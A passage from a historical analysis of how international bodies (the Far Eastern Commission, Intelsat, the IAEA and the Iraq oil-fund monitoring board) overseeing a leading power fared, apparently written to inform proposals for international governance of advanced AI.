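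The United States made its vote conditional on the commission hearing from MacArthur before settling when and how to announce the decision. He replied that an announcement would look like "a display of force". On 1 November the British, New Zealand, Indian, Canadian and French members all supported Australia's call for prompt publication. McCoy consulted his government, then told them that a statement in time for the constitution's promulgation was impractical. The Australian Embassy in Washington still thought early publication very likely (*Embassy in Washington to Department of External Affairs*, 1946). Three weeks later most members still wanted the Japanese government or public to know of the decision, but the Embassy recognised that the United States would veto a motion for immediate publication.

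In January 1947 MacArthur informed Yoshida by private letter of the commission's decision on a review of the constitution. Yoshida replied that he had "carefully noted the contents". According to the National Diet Library's *Enactment of the Constitution of Japan*, the decision became public only on 20 March 1948, about six weeks before the review period began. The decision led to no change in the constitution.

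Timing explains much of the difference. The Diet was still amending the constitution in September 1946, so the commission could ask for one sentence, see whether it appeared, and object if it did not. A review had to begin after the constitution was in force, when the commission could compel a change only with American consent. The civilian rule also extended a principle the United States had voted for in July, and Whitney could pass it to Yoshida privately. The review needed publicity, because Japanese voters had to know that the Allies had invited them to reconsider their constitution. MacArthur regarded that publicity as an attack on his work, and there was no announcement while the commission's members disagreed about it.

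### An American chairman against an American general

McCoy supported the commission against MacArthur for several months. He joined the unanimous vote of 20 March, a week after Secretary of State James Byrnes had promised that the constitution would come before the commission "in some way or other". On 25 April he telegraphed MacArthur on his own initiative, urging him to let the commission consider the constitution before it was completed. When MacArthur's statement denying the commission's powers arrived in June, McCoy told the members that it was the general's personal opinion and not necessarily the American government's.

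The dispute was therefore partly between the State Department and an American general. This helped the commission, because no vote could pass without the United States, and the support of McCoy, the American representative, let the commission put its demand to see the draft on record. But McCoy could not give MacArthur orders, which came through the Joint Chiefs. Once the US government decided to back MacArthur on publication, McCoy did too.

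Under Stone's theory, a leading power overrides an institution when its own interests are strongly affected. But a notice about a future review hardly threatened a vital American interest. It seems to have mattered more that the commander in Tokyo objected vehemently and that Washington would have had to overrule him in public.

### Whether the commission was too slow

MacArthur's defenders made the practical argument that deliberation by the commission would take time. Kenneth Colegrove, an American political scientist who advised headquarters on the constitution, wrote this to McCoy in April 1946. He knew from Japanese intellectuals that the draft had wide support, according to the National Diet Library's *Far Eastern Commission Request for Consultation on Japanese Constitution*. The commission first met almost six months after the surrender. It agreed on its basic principles more than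 four months after that, when the constitution was already before the Diet. Any of four governments could veto its decisions, and the Soviet Union wanted a rule that would have delayed the constitution until Moscow consented.

This is a fair argument for not making the constitution depend on the commission's approval, but it doesn't explain well why headquarters drafted in secret in February. Whitney mentioned the coming election campaign in his memorandum as a reason to settle the question of authority, but his staff knew that the commission was about to start work and that its first policy decision would end MacArthur's freedom of action. The American side also caused some of the later delay. MacArthur's refusal to send an officer took seven weeks to reach the members, whereas the commission needed four days to act on the Chinese delegation's point about civilian ministers. The members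 also did not value speed for its own sake. In May they required that the Japanese have "adequate time and opportunity" to discuss the constitution, and this requirement did go to MacArthur as a directive, which Hilldring (1946) enclosed in *Communication From the Far Eastern Commission for Transmittal to the Supreme Commander*.

### After the constitution

The commission then adopted policies less often. Its review decision of October 1946 was the 21st in a series of policies that had begun in March, a rate of about three a month. From July 1947 to December 1948 it adopted thirteen, or fewer than one a month. The summary *Far Eastern Commission* groups these under disarmament, democratisation and a self-sustaining economy, and the first group included a ban on any ministry of war. Other decisions dealt with war crimes trials, foreign trade and the division of reparations. Daniels judges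 that the commission mostly approved policies long after MacArthur had carried them out. The civilian rule is a small exception to this pattern.

The State Department's list of documents *Occupation and control of Japan* shows that the United States kept its power to issue interim directives and used it as late as May 1949. By then MacArthur had cited the commission's authority to resist informal pressure from his own government. In *General of the Army Douglas MacArthur to the Under Secretary*, MacArthur (1948) wrote that the commission's policies were controlling because the United States had given up "complete unilateral direction" at Moscow. He wanted Washington to stop approaching him informally and to give its instructions openly, within the Moscow terms.

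In Tokyo, the Allied Council found it harder to get information. When the Soviet member asked in April 1946 how the purge of wartime leaders was going, Whitney replied with a three-hour speech that listed more than a hundred ultranationalist societies. The Chinese member proposed expert sub-committees that could investigate for themselves, but the American chairman refused to take part. Members received draft directives 48 hours before MacArthur was due to issue them. Ball suggested telling members about important orders while the staff were still studying them, and the chairman called the suggestion "fantastic".

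The council did affect land reform. MacArthur's staff were dissatisfied with a Japanese law of December 1945 and put the problem to the council in May. Ball wrote detailed recommendations, which the other members broadly supported. Headquarters told the Japanese government to prepare a new bill along those lines, and the Diet passed it in October. Ball (1946), in *Ball to Department of External Affairs*, reported that the act contained all his proposals except two supplementary safeguards. MacArthur already wanted a stronger law, so the council's influence was on its details.

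In August 1947 the chairman stopped supplying data on request. By Daniels' count, the members met 24 times in 1949 and found nothing to discuss until December, when the chairman put the issue of Japanese prisoners held by the Soviet Union on the agenda and the Soviet member walked out. The council last met in April 1952, five days before Japan regained its independence. At that meeting the Soviet member denounced the peace treaty as illegal, and the Chinese member, who had no instructions, expressed no view on the council's closure.

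## Intelsat and the American company that ran it, 1964–1979

The United States gave up its veto in Intelsat, the organisation that owned the first worldwide network of communications satellites, while it still led the world in that technology. It had kept its veto in the Far Eastern Commission until the occupation ended.

Intelsat began in August 1964 as a consortium, mostly of industrial countries. Its members owned the satellites jointly, in proportion to what they paid. They made the Communications Satellite Corporation (COMSAT), a private American company, the manager. COMSAT was also the largest owner, and its 61% share gave it most of the votes on the committee that was supposed to supervise it. New agreements that took effect in 1973 limited its vote to 40% and ended its time as manager in 1979.

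### Why the United States shared the network

The United States did not need partners for their money or technology. COMSAT raised $200 million by selling shares in June 1964, as much as the members expected the whole system to cost, and had ordered the first satellite before anyone signed the Intelsat agreement. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), which recounts the share sale and the order, favours Intelsat as a model for an international project to build human-level AI.

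Forethought attributes the decision to share mainly to the Cold War. President John F. Kennedy wanted a quick success in space after the Soviet Union put the first man there, and a network that reached poor countries would spread American influence. Left alone, the telephone company AT&T would probably have built a system for the busy routes between rich countries. Any global network also needed foreign consent, because each country had to build a ground station or let someone else build one.

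Some senators disagreed and filibustered. Abbott Washburn, who later led the American delegation in the renegotiation of Intelsat, told Seavey (1985), in *Interview with Abbott Washburn*, that they wanted the United States to keep the technology and lease circuits to other countries. Kennedy's view prevailed, and the Communications Satellite Act of 1962 provided for a company with private shareholders, three directors appointed by the president and a duty to work with other nations.

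The US State Department's *Position Paper for the United States Delegation* (1964), written before the first meeting with European governments, in Rome in February 1964, said that American bargaining power "may well be at its peak" during the early years. American officials expected the Europeans to demand assurances about the permanent organisation in return for letting COMSAT manage the temporary one.

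COMSAT wanted to negotiate with countries one at a time, but the Europeans insisted on negotiating as a group. Chayes, the State Department's legal adviser, hesitated to press the company because most of Congress wanted his department kept out of the matter (*Memorandum From the Legal Adviser (Chayes) to the Under Secretary of State*). But within days he told the Europeans that an American delegation would come in April.

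The Europeans also disliked a Pentagon proposal to reserve about half of the system for the American government, including its armed forces. Sweden and Austria reportedly said they could not join on those terms. The military later built separate systems, but the proposal also had opponents in Washington, so the European objections may not have been decisive.

### What the 1964 voting rules allowed

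The interim agreement gave each member votes equal to its percentage share. The UK Foreign Office's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966) lists 61 votes for the United States, 8.4 for Britain, 6.1 each for France and West Germany, 3.75 for Canada, 2.75 for Australia and 2 for Japan. The European members together had 30.5. Forethought puts the American share at 60.1%.

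Ordinary business needed only a simple majority of the votes cast, so COMSAT could decide it alone. Fourteen kinds of decision needed at least 12.5 more votes than the largest member held. The United States held 61, so the threshold was 73.5. These decisions included the type of satellite, the budget, charges to users, large contracts, launches and COMSAT's fee.

If the committee had not decided after 60 days, the required margin fell to 8.5, or 69.5 votes in all. The lower margin applied to the choice of satellites, budget items, contracts and launches, but only for the first satellites and the basic global system planned for 1967. The table shows some combinations, assuming every member has a voice on the committee. Countries with less than 1.5% had to share a seat.

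| Members in favour | Votes | Enough at first (73.5)? | Enough after 60 days (69.5)? |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States alone | 61.0 | No | No |
| United States and Britain | 69.4 | No | No |
| United States, Canada, Australia and Japan | 69.5 | No | Yes |
| United States, France and West Germany | 73.2 | No | Yes |
| United States, Britain and France | 75.5 | Yes | Yes |
| Everyone except the United States | 39.0 | No | No |

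The United States could therefore block anything on the list. Other members needed more than 26.5 of their 39 votes to block a proposal that COMSAT supported. Britain, France and West Germany together had only 20.6, so they needed votes from other members, but a united Europe had enough to block a proposal.

After 60 days, COMSAT could outvote a united Europe if Canada, Australia and Japan all sided with it, since together they had exactly the 8.5 votes it needed. According to Forethought, the United States had insisted on including those three countries in the negotiations as a counterweight to Europe.

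New members could have up to 17% of the votes between them, and the founders' shares shrank in proportion. At that limit the American share would be 61% × 0.83, or 50.6% (Forethought gives a minimum of 50.5%), so COMSAT would keep its majority however many countries joined. Europe's founding members would fall to about 25.3% and could no longer block a decision by themselves, because COMSAT could get the extra 12.5 votes it needed from the new members.

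### Who decided in practice

The agreement required the committee to try to act unanimously, and Forethought reports that it made most decisions that way. COMSAT may have adjusted its proposals until everyone could accept them, or the other members may have seen no point in voting against a company that would win anyway.

COMSAT had an advantage because it prepared the committee's decisions. It drew up the annual programme and budget, recommended the type of satellite, and invited and evaluated bids. The committee had to approve any contract above $500,000, so the default rule favoured the committee, but it was usually judging work that COMSAT had already done. Its position was close to that of the overseer in Aghion and Tirole's model. However, its members had better access to information than Britain had during the Manhattan Project. They could inspect COMSAT's accounts, demand the information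 they needed for their committee work, and nominate technicians to help assess designs.

Intelsat settled its biggest technical question the way the US government wanted, by adopting geostationary satellites, which stay above the same point on the Earth and work with simpler ground stations. In 1966 it gave the American company TRW a $32 million contract for six satellites intended to provide the global system, according to Electronics World's *Communications Satellites* (1969).

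The allies had negotiated a rule that work should go to member countries roughly in proportion to their shares, but only when bids were comparable in quality, price and delivery. European companies would have struggled to make a comparable bid for a complete satellite, since the first European communications satellite did not fly until 1974. Members could also use inventions from Intelsat's contracts without paying royalties, but only in equipment for Intelsat's own system and not in launch rockets, which Europe most obviously lacked.

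The evidence of influence is clearer on a smaller matter. In 1967 the United States proposed a minimum share of 0.025% for the smallest members. It later raised the figure to 0.05%, the share at which the committee had been admitting small countries regardless of how much they expected to use the system. According to *INTELSAT Conference Issues* (Doyle and Miller, 1968), American officials attributed the committee's acceptance of the higher figure to persistent requests from small countries.

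Some hard bargaining probably preceded the unanimous decisions. *Satellite communications* (Wasserman, 1979) attributes the form the technology took to conflict and negotiation among shifting alliances of states and companies. Even so, the Europeans seem to have agreed to the early satellites more out of deference than because they had influenced the decisions. They knew that COMSAT could outvote them after 60 days with three allies, and that they would have a chance to renegotiate within a few years.

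### How the veto ended

The interim agreement required the committee to report on permanent arrangements by 1 January 1969. The United States then had to call a conference within three months, and the parties were to aim for a new agreement by the start of 1970. But the interim terms remained in force until the members replaced them, so delay helped COMSAT.

In October 1967 the United States proposed requiring a two-thirds majority for important decisions. It expected to have more than a third of the votes for several years, so the rule would have preserved its veto. European governments replied that neither one country nor the two or three largest together should be able to block or impose a decision.

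By November 1968 American officials had concluded that a permanent veto was "not obtainable". Doyle and Miller discussed trading the veto for a guarantee that COMSAT would remain manager for a fixed period. They preferred barring vetoes by one or two countries to cutting American votes, because they were almost certain the United States could find other members to support it on anything important.

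The officials also recommended that each government have one vote at the conference. They thought America's partners would resent weighted voting and treat it as proof that the United States meant to dominate Intelsat. So although COMSAT had a majority on the committee, the United States did not have one at the conference that would write the new rules.

The talks took 27 months. Washburn told Seavey that France was among the most difficult participants and that a package of compromises from Japan and Australia in 1970 led to the breakthrough. Governments agreed on the text in May 1971, and the new terms, called the definitive agreements, took effect in February 1973.

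Under the *Agreement Relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organisation (INTELSAT)* (1971), no member of the new board of governors could cast more than 40% of the votes. Any excess went in equal parts to the other governors. A substantive decision needed the support of either at least four governors with two-thirds of the votes or all but three of the governors, however many votes they held.

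Suppose the board has 20 governors and the American one has 40% of the votes. The other 19 have 60%, which is less than two-thirds, but any 17 of them can pass a decision whatever their share of the votes. To block a decision they support, the United States therefore needs at least three allies, however small their shares. To pass its own decision by the two-thirds route, it needs at least three other governors who together hold a further 26.7% of the votes. Previously, COMSAT had needed a further 12.5% for the reserved subjects and no other votes for ordinary business.

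COMSAT kept the technical management for another six years under a contract, which resembles the exchange Doyle and Miller had discussed. For the first few years, Intelsat's secretary general could observe COMSAT's major contract negotiations but could not take part in them or supervise the company. A director general, due to take office by the end of 1976, would supervise COMSAT until the contract ended and then take over.

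COMSAT's people could still take part after the change of management. The director general had to contract out as much technical work as was practicable, and COMSAT could compete for it. By 1985 the director general was Richard Colino, who had represented COMSAT on the American delegation that negotiated the agreements.

### Why the United States gave way

The duty to renegotiate ensured that the members would discuss control in a conference where COMSAT had no majority, but it did not determine what they would agree to. The United States could have prolonged the talks, and COMSAT did operate under the interim terms for three years past the target date.

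Europe's growing technical ability is a weaker explanation for the new terms than it first appears. According to Forethought, both sides in 1964 expected the American lead to shrink, which helps explain why Europe accepted poor terms in exchange for a second negotiation. But the parties settled the new terms three years before an American rocket launched the first European communications satellite, and eight years before Europe had its own launcher. The United States could also slow its competitors. *NSAM 338* (1965), a presidential directive revised in 1967, allowed the government to withhold space technology while supporting a single global system.

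The best-supported explanation is that the United States needed willing partners. An international call by satellite required a ground station and a telephone operator at the other end, and operators could use undersea cables instead. Intelsat grew from 69 to 79 members during the talks. Washburn said COMSAT's managers recognised that American traffic would grow more slowly than everyone else's, so the company's share would fall anyway. The arguments against the veto that Doyle and Miller reported were political, namely that keeping it might alienate Europe and Latin America and discourage the Soviet bloc from joining. The two officials did not mention European rockets in that discussion.

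This fits Stone's account of a leading power that accepts fewer formal rights to keep others in an organisation. The government accepted the outcome more easily than some in the company did. Washburn thought that COMSAT's chairman, General James McCormack, felt it almost as a personal defeat.

The United States also gave way on separate satellite systems. It had wanted a single global network, while European countries wanted the right to build a regional one. The compromise required members planning an international system to consult Intelsat's assembly, where each country had one vote. The assembly would judge whether the system was technically compatible and whether it would cause Intelsat "significant economic harm", but it could only make recommendations. Washburn recalled a long argument over sanctions, which the negotiators left out.

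The assembly's recommendations mattered more to countries without rockets than to the United States, which could launch its own satellites. Correspondence published by the US State Department shows that American assurances to Europe about launching its satellites depended partly on what the assembly found. In 1984 President Ronald Reagan allowed American companies to compete with Intelsat, and by September 1985 the American communications regulator had approved several separate systems. Washburn told Seavey that the United States could go ahead even if the assembly objected, though it would be "thumbing its nose" at almost every other country.

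## The International Atomic Energy Agency and states that control their own sites

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has its own inspectors, laboratories and cameras, and a legal right to enter the sites it oversees. The committees that dealt with the wartime bomb and occupied Japan had none of these, which is partly why some people want an "IAEA for AI". In 2025, IAEA inspectors spent more than 14,000 days in the field and worked at more than 1,400 facilities and other locations, according to Anews' *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant IAEA access* (2026). But each state controls its own sites and can refuse to let the inspectors in.

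Most of the agency's inspection rights come from the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970. Members without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and must accept inspection. The treaty recognises the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China as nuclear-weapon states and does not require them to accept inspection.

### What inspectors can check

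The agency's checks, called *safeguards*, work much like an audit. A state declares what nuclear material it has, where the material is and how its plants are designed. Inspectors count and weigh the material, send samples to a laboratory and compare the results with the state's records. Between visits, cameras record the material, and seals show whether anyone has opened a container.

Every member without nuclear weapons has to sign a *comprehensive safeguards agreement*. Iran's agreement with the IAEA, for example, covers all material in peaceful nuclear activities on its territory or under its control. But routine inspections take place where the state has declared that it keeps material, so a state could pass all of them while running a secret plant elsewhere.

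If the agency finds a state's account inadequate, it can request a *special inspection*, which may extend to places the state has not declared. Inspectors can enter only with the state's consent. If the state refuses, the agency's 35-member Board of Governors can declare access urgent and essential, but the site stays closed in the meantime, so the default favours the state. The agency has one advantage in such a dispute, which is that the Board can act on a finding that inspectors cannot verify that no material has been diverted, without proof that any is missing.

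The *Additional Protocol*, a supplementary agreement that the agency introduced in 1997, gives inspectors more information and lets them visit more places at short notice. It covers activities that ordinary material accounting largely leaves out, such as uranium mining and the manufacture of enrichment equipment. According to the IAEA, 182 states had comprehensive agreements in force in 2024, and 137 of them also had the Protocol. The agency concluded that all nuclear material was in peaceful use in 75 of the 137. For another 61, it could conclude this only about the material they had declared. Its evaluations take years, so the narrower conclusion does not mean it suspected those states. The European Union's diplomatic service, the EEAS, reported 63 unfinished evaluations in 2026.

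All these rights depend on agreements states have accepted. John Carlson, a safeguards specialist who has written about North Korea, notes that the agency's mandate can be as wide or as narrow as the parties choose.

The agency has little power to punish. If the Board finds that a state has broken its agreement, it can report the state to the United Nations (UN) Security Council, which can order sanctions or authorise force. The council's five permanent members, each with a veto, are the five states that the treaty allows to have nuclear weapons. NTI's *What Is Safeguards Effectiveness?* lists three things that make an arms control agreement viable: the ability to detect a significant violation, timely detection, and the response. Inspectors can provide the first two, but governments decide the response.

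### Inspection by invitation

In 1967, while the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty was still being negotiated, President Lyndon Johnson offered to open American civilian nuclear plants to inspection by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Industrial countries such as West Germany feared that inspection would burden their nuclear companies while American ones escaped it. They had some leverage because the United States wanted them to sign. *U.S.-IAEA Safeguards Agreement*, a page by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses American civilian plants, still gives the agreement's purpose as showing other countries that inspection will not put them at an economic disadvantage.

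The American government decides which sites to offer the agency. It leaves out those of direct national security significance and may add or remove others "as it deems appropriate", according to the agreement quoted in the NRC's *IAEA Safeguards*. It sends the list to Congress before sending it to the agency. The national security exclusion also applies to the American version of the Additional Protocol, which the U.S. Code describes as completely voluntary.

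*IAEA Domestic Inspections in the US*, a conference paper from Oak Ridge National Laboratory, reported that about 300 facilities were on the list in around 2016. The IAEA had carried out more than 700 inspections since 1981, at about 20 of those facilities (roughly 7%). The NRC's figures cover only the plants it licenses. Its *Implementing IAEA Safeguards* reported in December 2020 that the IAEA had inspected 12 of these plants since 1980 and had selected none for inspection since 2010. Another NRC page puts the number inspected at 13.

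The small number is mostly the agency's choice. It usually picks plants that trade internationally, or where it can practise methods for use in other countries. It has little reason to spend inspectors' time looking for diversion in a state that may legally build bombs and keeps its weapons sites off the list. The website Hiroshima for Peace took these figures from the agency's annual report for 2019:

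| State | Facilities under safeguards or holding safeguarded material |
|---|---|
| China | Power reactor, research reactor, enrichment plant |
| France | Fuel fabrication plant, reprocessing plant, enrichment plant |
| Russia | One storage facility |
| United Kingdom | Enrichment plant, two storage facilities |
| United States | One storage facility |

That is eleven facilities in the five states with the most nuclear weapons and some of the largest nuclear industries, while Iran alone has declared 22. So the weaker states' leverage in the 1960s got inspectors into American plants, but on terms that do not limit what the United States does with its weapons.

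### Iraq before and after 1991

Iraq had a comprehensive safeguards agreement, and inspectors regularly visited its research centre at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, where they found the declared reactor fuel in order. Iraq was also running a large secret nuclear weapons programme, some of it close to the places they inspected. The programme came to light after Iraq's defeat in the 1991 Gulf War, according to *Nuclear Safeguards and the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1995), a report to the US Congress by the Office of Technology Assessment.

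The inspectors had checked what Iraq declared, which did not include the programme. The agency could have asked for a special inspection, but it had never used one to look for suspected undeclared material and had little information about where to look. Even the declared material was less safe than the clean record suggested. After invading Kuwait in August 1990, Iraq began a crash effort to build a bomb from the uranium in its inspected reactor fuel before the agency could notice.

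In April 1991 the Security Council required Iraq to disclose and destroy the programme as a condition of the ceasefire. Inspectors could now go anywhere in Iraq, take documents, and remove or destroy what they found, and an embargo on Iraqi oil would last until Iraq complied. Iraq still resisted. In June its soldiers fired warning shots as inspectors photographed lorries carrying enrichment equipment. In September they surrounded a team in a Baghdad car park for four days because it would not give up documents about the weapons programme, most of which the inspectors kept. By early 1994 the agency had demolished the main weapons buildings and shipped the remaining weapons-usable material out of the country.

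The overseer clearly had influence in Iraq, but Iraq had lost a war and faced an embargo and the threat of more bombing. When the council's members disagreed about how long to keep up the pressure, Iraq cooperated less. The inspectors left in December 1998, just before American and British air strikes, and could not return for almost four years.

In March 2003 the agency told the council that it had found no evidence of a revived nuclear programme in Iraq. The United States and its allies invaded anyway, less than two weeks later. American investigators confirmed after the invasion that Iraq had ended the programme in 1991. The decision to invade despite the agency's report fits Stone's account of how leading powers override institutions.

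### North Korea and the refused inspection

North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in December 1985, but its safeguards agreement did not take effect until April 1992, according to the IAEA's *DPRK Briefing Book* (2003). It submitted its first declaration in May. Inspectors soon found that the declared plutonium did not match the waste from its production, which suggested that North Korea had made plutonium it had not declared.

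The agency had learned from Iraq not to confine itself to declared sites. It asked to see two places that appeared to store nuclear waste, and North Korea refused. The director general then requested a special inspection, the first aimed at suspected undeclared material. In March 1993 North Korea responded by announcing it would leave the treaty. On 1 April the Board found North Korea in non-compliance and reported it to the Security Council, according to an IAEA notice.

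The council called on North Korea to comply but imposed no sanctions. In June 1993 North Korea suspended its withdrawal but still did not open the two sites. The following spring it unloaded the fuel from its main reactor without letting inspectors take the measurements they needed to work out how much plutonium it had made in earlier years. The unloading destroyed much of the evidence the agency wanted.

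The United States negotiated an end to the crisis in October 1994. It promised North Korea two power reactors and regular deliveries of fuel oil, and North Korea agreed to freeze its reactor and the plant that separated plutonium. North Korea did not have to account for the missing plutonium until much of the first new reactor was complete, and construction never got that far. Inspectors stayed at the site and could confirm that the freeze was holding, but American leverage had brought it about. The freeze lasted eight years. When the deal collapsed in late 2002, North Korea expelled the inspectors. It left the treaty in January 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

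Within a year of its first inspections, the agency had found the discrepancy, identified two sites that might explain it and put the matter before the UN Security Council. But none of the council's permanent members, which included North Korea's neighbour and ally China, was ready to accept the consequences of forcing North Korea to open the sites.

### Iran from the 2015 agreement to late 2026

Less than 1% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Enrichment raises that share. Power reactors typically use uranium enriched to 3% to 5%, and bombs need about 90%. In 2015 Iran agreed with six powers to enrich uranium to no more than 3.67% and keep only a small stockpile, in return for sanctions relief. It also agreed to apply the Additional Protocol and let inspectors monitor the workshops that made its centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium.

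The agency's reports showed Iran keeping within the limits on enrichment and on its uranium stockpile until 2019, when it began to exceed them. By then the United States had left the agreement and restored its own sanctions. In February 2021 Iran stopped applying the Protocol. It also went back to an older rule on new facilities, under which 180 days' notice before nuclear material arrived was normally enough. The current rule requires a state to tell the agency as soon as it decides to build a facility. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions* (2026) reports that inspectors lost access to the centrifuge workshops, so the agency no longer knows how many centrifuges Iran has.

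Inspectors could still visit Iran's declared enrichment plants and measure their output. They had also detected traces of uranium at undeclared sites (ABC News, *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council*, 2026), which Iran had failed to explain satisfactorily. On 12 June 2025 the Board found that Iran's failures to cooperate over such material since 2019 amounted to non-compliance.

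Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites the next day, and the United States bombed three of them on 22 June. The agency withdrew all its inspectors for their safety. Iran then passed a law suspending cooperation, although the agency holds that a state cannot lawfully suspend its safeguards agreement.

Access recovered for a few months. In September 2025 the two sides agreed on procedures in Cairo, and by 19 November inspectors had visited many of the undamaged facilities, according to the director general, Rafael Grossi, in a statement to the Board (IAEA, 2025). The next day the Board passed a resolution demanding a full account of Iran's uranium, and Iran declared the Cairo agreement void. New American and Israeli attacks from 28 February 2026 halted inspections again. Since then inspectors have been able to work only at the Bushehr nuclear power plant.

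Iran's ambassador told the Board that the strikes had made safe access to the damaged sites "materially impossible", according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). Physical damage cannot be the whole explanation, because 13 of the 22 declared facilities escaped the 2025 strikes and inspectors had returned to many of them that autumn. Iran's nuclear chief also raised a political objection, saying on 29 November 2026 that the agency could not demand inspections while refusing to condemn the attacks, according to The Times of Israel's *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes* (2026). Grossi had said repeatedly that nobody should ever attack nuclear facilities. But the agency could not protect the sites it inspected, and the United States, which had bombed some of them, backed the next resolution against Iran for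 keeping inspectors out.

The largest uncertainty concerns Iran's uranium enriched to as much as 60%. The agency estimated that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of it when the 2025 attacks began, and had itself verified all but 8 kilograms. That amount contains up to about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, more than ten times the 25 kilograms the agency treats as roughly enough for one bomb. Nobody from the agency has seen the material since. In early 2026, satellite pictures showed regular traffic at the entrance to tunnels at Isfahan where Iran had stored some of it. Iran had also declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan just before the attacks, and the agency still does not know the plant's exact location.

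Grossi told the Security Council on 27 October 2026 that remote monitoring had shown no sign that Iran was repairing or rebuilding the bombed facilities, but that nothing could replace access (Arab News' *No sign Iran is rebuilding nuclear sites*). The agency repeated in its 13 November report that it could not rule out diversion (Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*). This gap in the evidence does not show that Iran has moved any uranium towards a weapon.

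### Why the Security Council acted in 2006 and not in 2026

The Board first reported Iran to the council in 2006 for failing to cooperate with an investigation into undeclared activities. The council ordered Iran to halt some of its nuclear work and imposed several rounds of sanctions when Iran did not comply. Relief from those sanctions was a large part of what Iran gained from the 2015 agreement.

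On 9 September 2026 the Board reported Iran again, by 23 votes to 3 with 8 abstentions. Russia and China voted against and said the decision had no legal basis. Eight days later they vetoed an extension for the experts who were to monitor UN sanctions on Iran. The National's *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring* (2026) reports that the Security Council's Iran sanctions committee could not work either, because members had not agreed on a chair.

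The underlying dispute is over whether the sanctions still exist. Britain, France and Germany used a clause in the 2015 agreement to restore them in 2025. Russia and China reject that step and say all such measures ended on 18 October 2025. According to Tehran Times' *Iran rejects UN Sec. Gen.’s report on expired resolution 2231* (2026), Iran took the same position in a letter of 2 December 2026 and also denied that the council could meet to discuss the matter under the resolution that had endorsed the agreement.

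The inspectors' complaint was at least as serious in 2026 as in 2006, since they had lost track of uranium much closer to weapons grade. But relations among the permanent members had changed since 2006, when Russia and China were willing to join the Western powers in pressuring Iran. By 2026 Britain was accusing Russia of using Iranian-designed drones in its war in Ukraine and of helping Iran evade sanctions. *Durable institution under fire?*, a study of the treaty's prospects, had warned that rivalry among several great powers might weaken the system in this way.

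### Whether the treaty has slowed the spread of nuclear weapons

The three episodes are a poor sample for judging the agency because they became famous through failure or crisis. A government that decided against building a bomb because inspectors might find out would leave little evidence of that decision. Defenders of the treaty point out that no country has produced nuclear weapons while subject to it and its safeguards. *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes two ways the treaty might work: inspections make cheating riskier by giving other states better information, and membership can affect a country's domestic politics.

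The political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu reviewed 13 statistical studies of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). Six linked the treaty with less proliferation, and seven had mixed or insignificant results. CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* explains why the treaty's effect is hard to measure. Some countries joined because they had no interest in a bomb, and they would not have built one anyway. Others joined reluctantly under pressure from allies, or later had new leaders who regretted the commitment. The treaty could have restrained only this second group, which is hard to identify because governments that want a bomb have good reason to hide it.

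Fuhrmann and Lupu tried to address this problem in 2016. They estimated how likely each country was to ratify the treaty in each year, then compared members with non-members that were similar on that and other measures. A non-member had a 6.65% chance of pursuing nuclear weapons in a given year, and a member had a 1.14% chance. If those chances stayed constant for ten years, about 50% of non-members and 11% of members would pursue nuclear weapons in that time.

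Their method can match countries only on things researchers can measure, which excludes a government's secret intentions. Fuhrmann and Lupu tested how much this could matter and concluded that such a hidden factor would have to be very strong to reverse their finding. Their result is the best statistical evidence that the treaty restrains its members. It is weaker evidence about the effect of IAEA inspections, because joining the treaty also brings a legal promise, access to civilian technology and pressure from allies, and the comparison cannot separate these effects.

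States' choices about which agreements to join may themselves be useful. Kaplow (2015) argues that when states can join several related agreements, other governments can learn what each state wants from which ones it joins, even if no single agreement changes anyone's behaviour. In a later book, Kaplow concluded that the treaty had slowed proliferation but that governments had enforced it inconsistently against violators.

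The effect also seems to depend on how far a state has already progressed towards a bomb. Mattiacci and Jones modelled that progress as a series of reversible stages. They found that the treaty and the institutions around it discourage states from starting a weapons programme, but make those that already have one less likely to give it up.

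## The board that monitored American spending of Iraqi oil money, 2003–2005

Two months after the invasion of Iraq, the UN Security Council agreed to let the American officials governing the country spend its oil income, on condition that they spent it openly and for the benefit of Iraqis, and that an international board oversaw the audits. The board had a right to see every relevant record, but it received its first audit only after the occupation government had spent or committed more than $19 billion and been dissolved.

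### What Resolution 1483 granted

The Coalition Provisional Authority (CPA), led by the American diplomat Paul Bremer, governed Iraq until 28 June 2004. Under Resolution 1483, of 22 May 2003, the Development Fund for Iraq received the country's oil export income, surplus money from the UN's Oil-for-Food programme and Iraqi assets frozen abroad. The fund's main account was at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. The CPA decided how to spend the money, in consultation with an interim Iraqi administration.

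The resolution also provided for the International Advisory and Monitoring Board, with one member each from the UN, the IMF, the World Bank and the Arab Fund for Economic and Social Development. The board's report on the occupation period includes its terms of reference. The CPA nominated and appointed the outside auditors, but the board had to approve their selection and the scope of their work. The board could order special audits, examine all relevant records and interview all relevant staff, and it had to publish every audit. It could decide by majority vote.

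The board had roughly the powers of a company's audit committee. It could advise the CPA on its financial controls, but it could not approve a contract in advance, stop a payment or make anyone return money. The CPA could therefore go on spending while the board waited for information. The board planned an office in Baghdad but never opened it because of the danger. Its members and their aides shared the administrative work.

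### How much the CPA spent before the first audit

| Event | Date | Days since previous event |
|---|---|---|
| Security Council adopts Resolution 1483 | 22 May 2003 | – |
| The four institutions approve the board's terms | 21 October 2003 | 152 |
| Board first meets | 5 December 2003 | 45 |
| Board approves the accounting firm KPMG as auditor | 24 March 2004 | 110 |
| CPA dissolves | 28 June 2004 | 96 |
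| KPMG presents its audit of May–December 2003 | 14 July 2004 | 16 |
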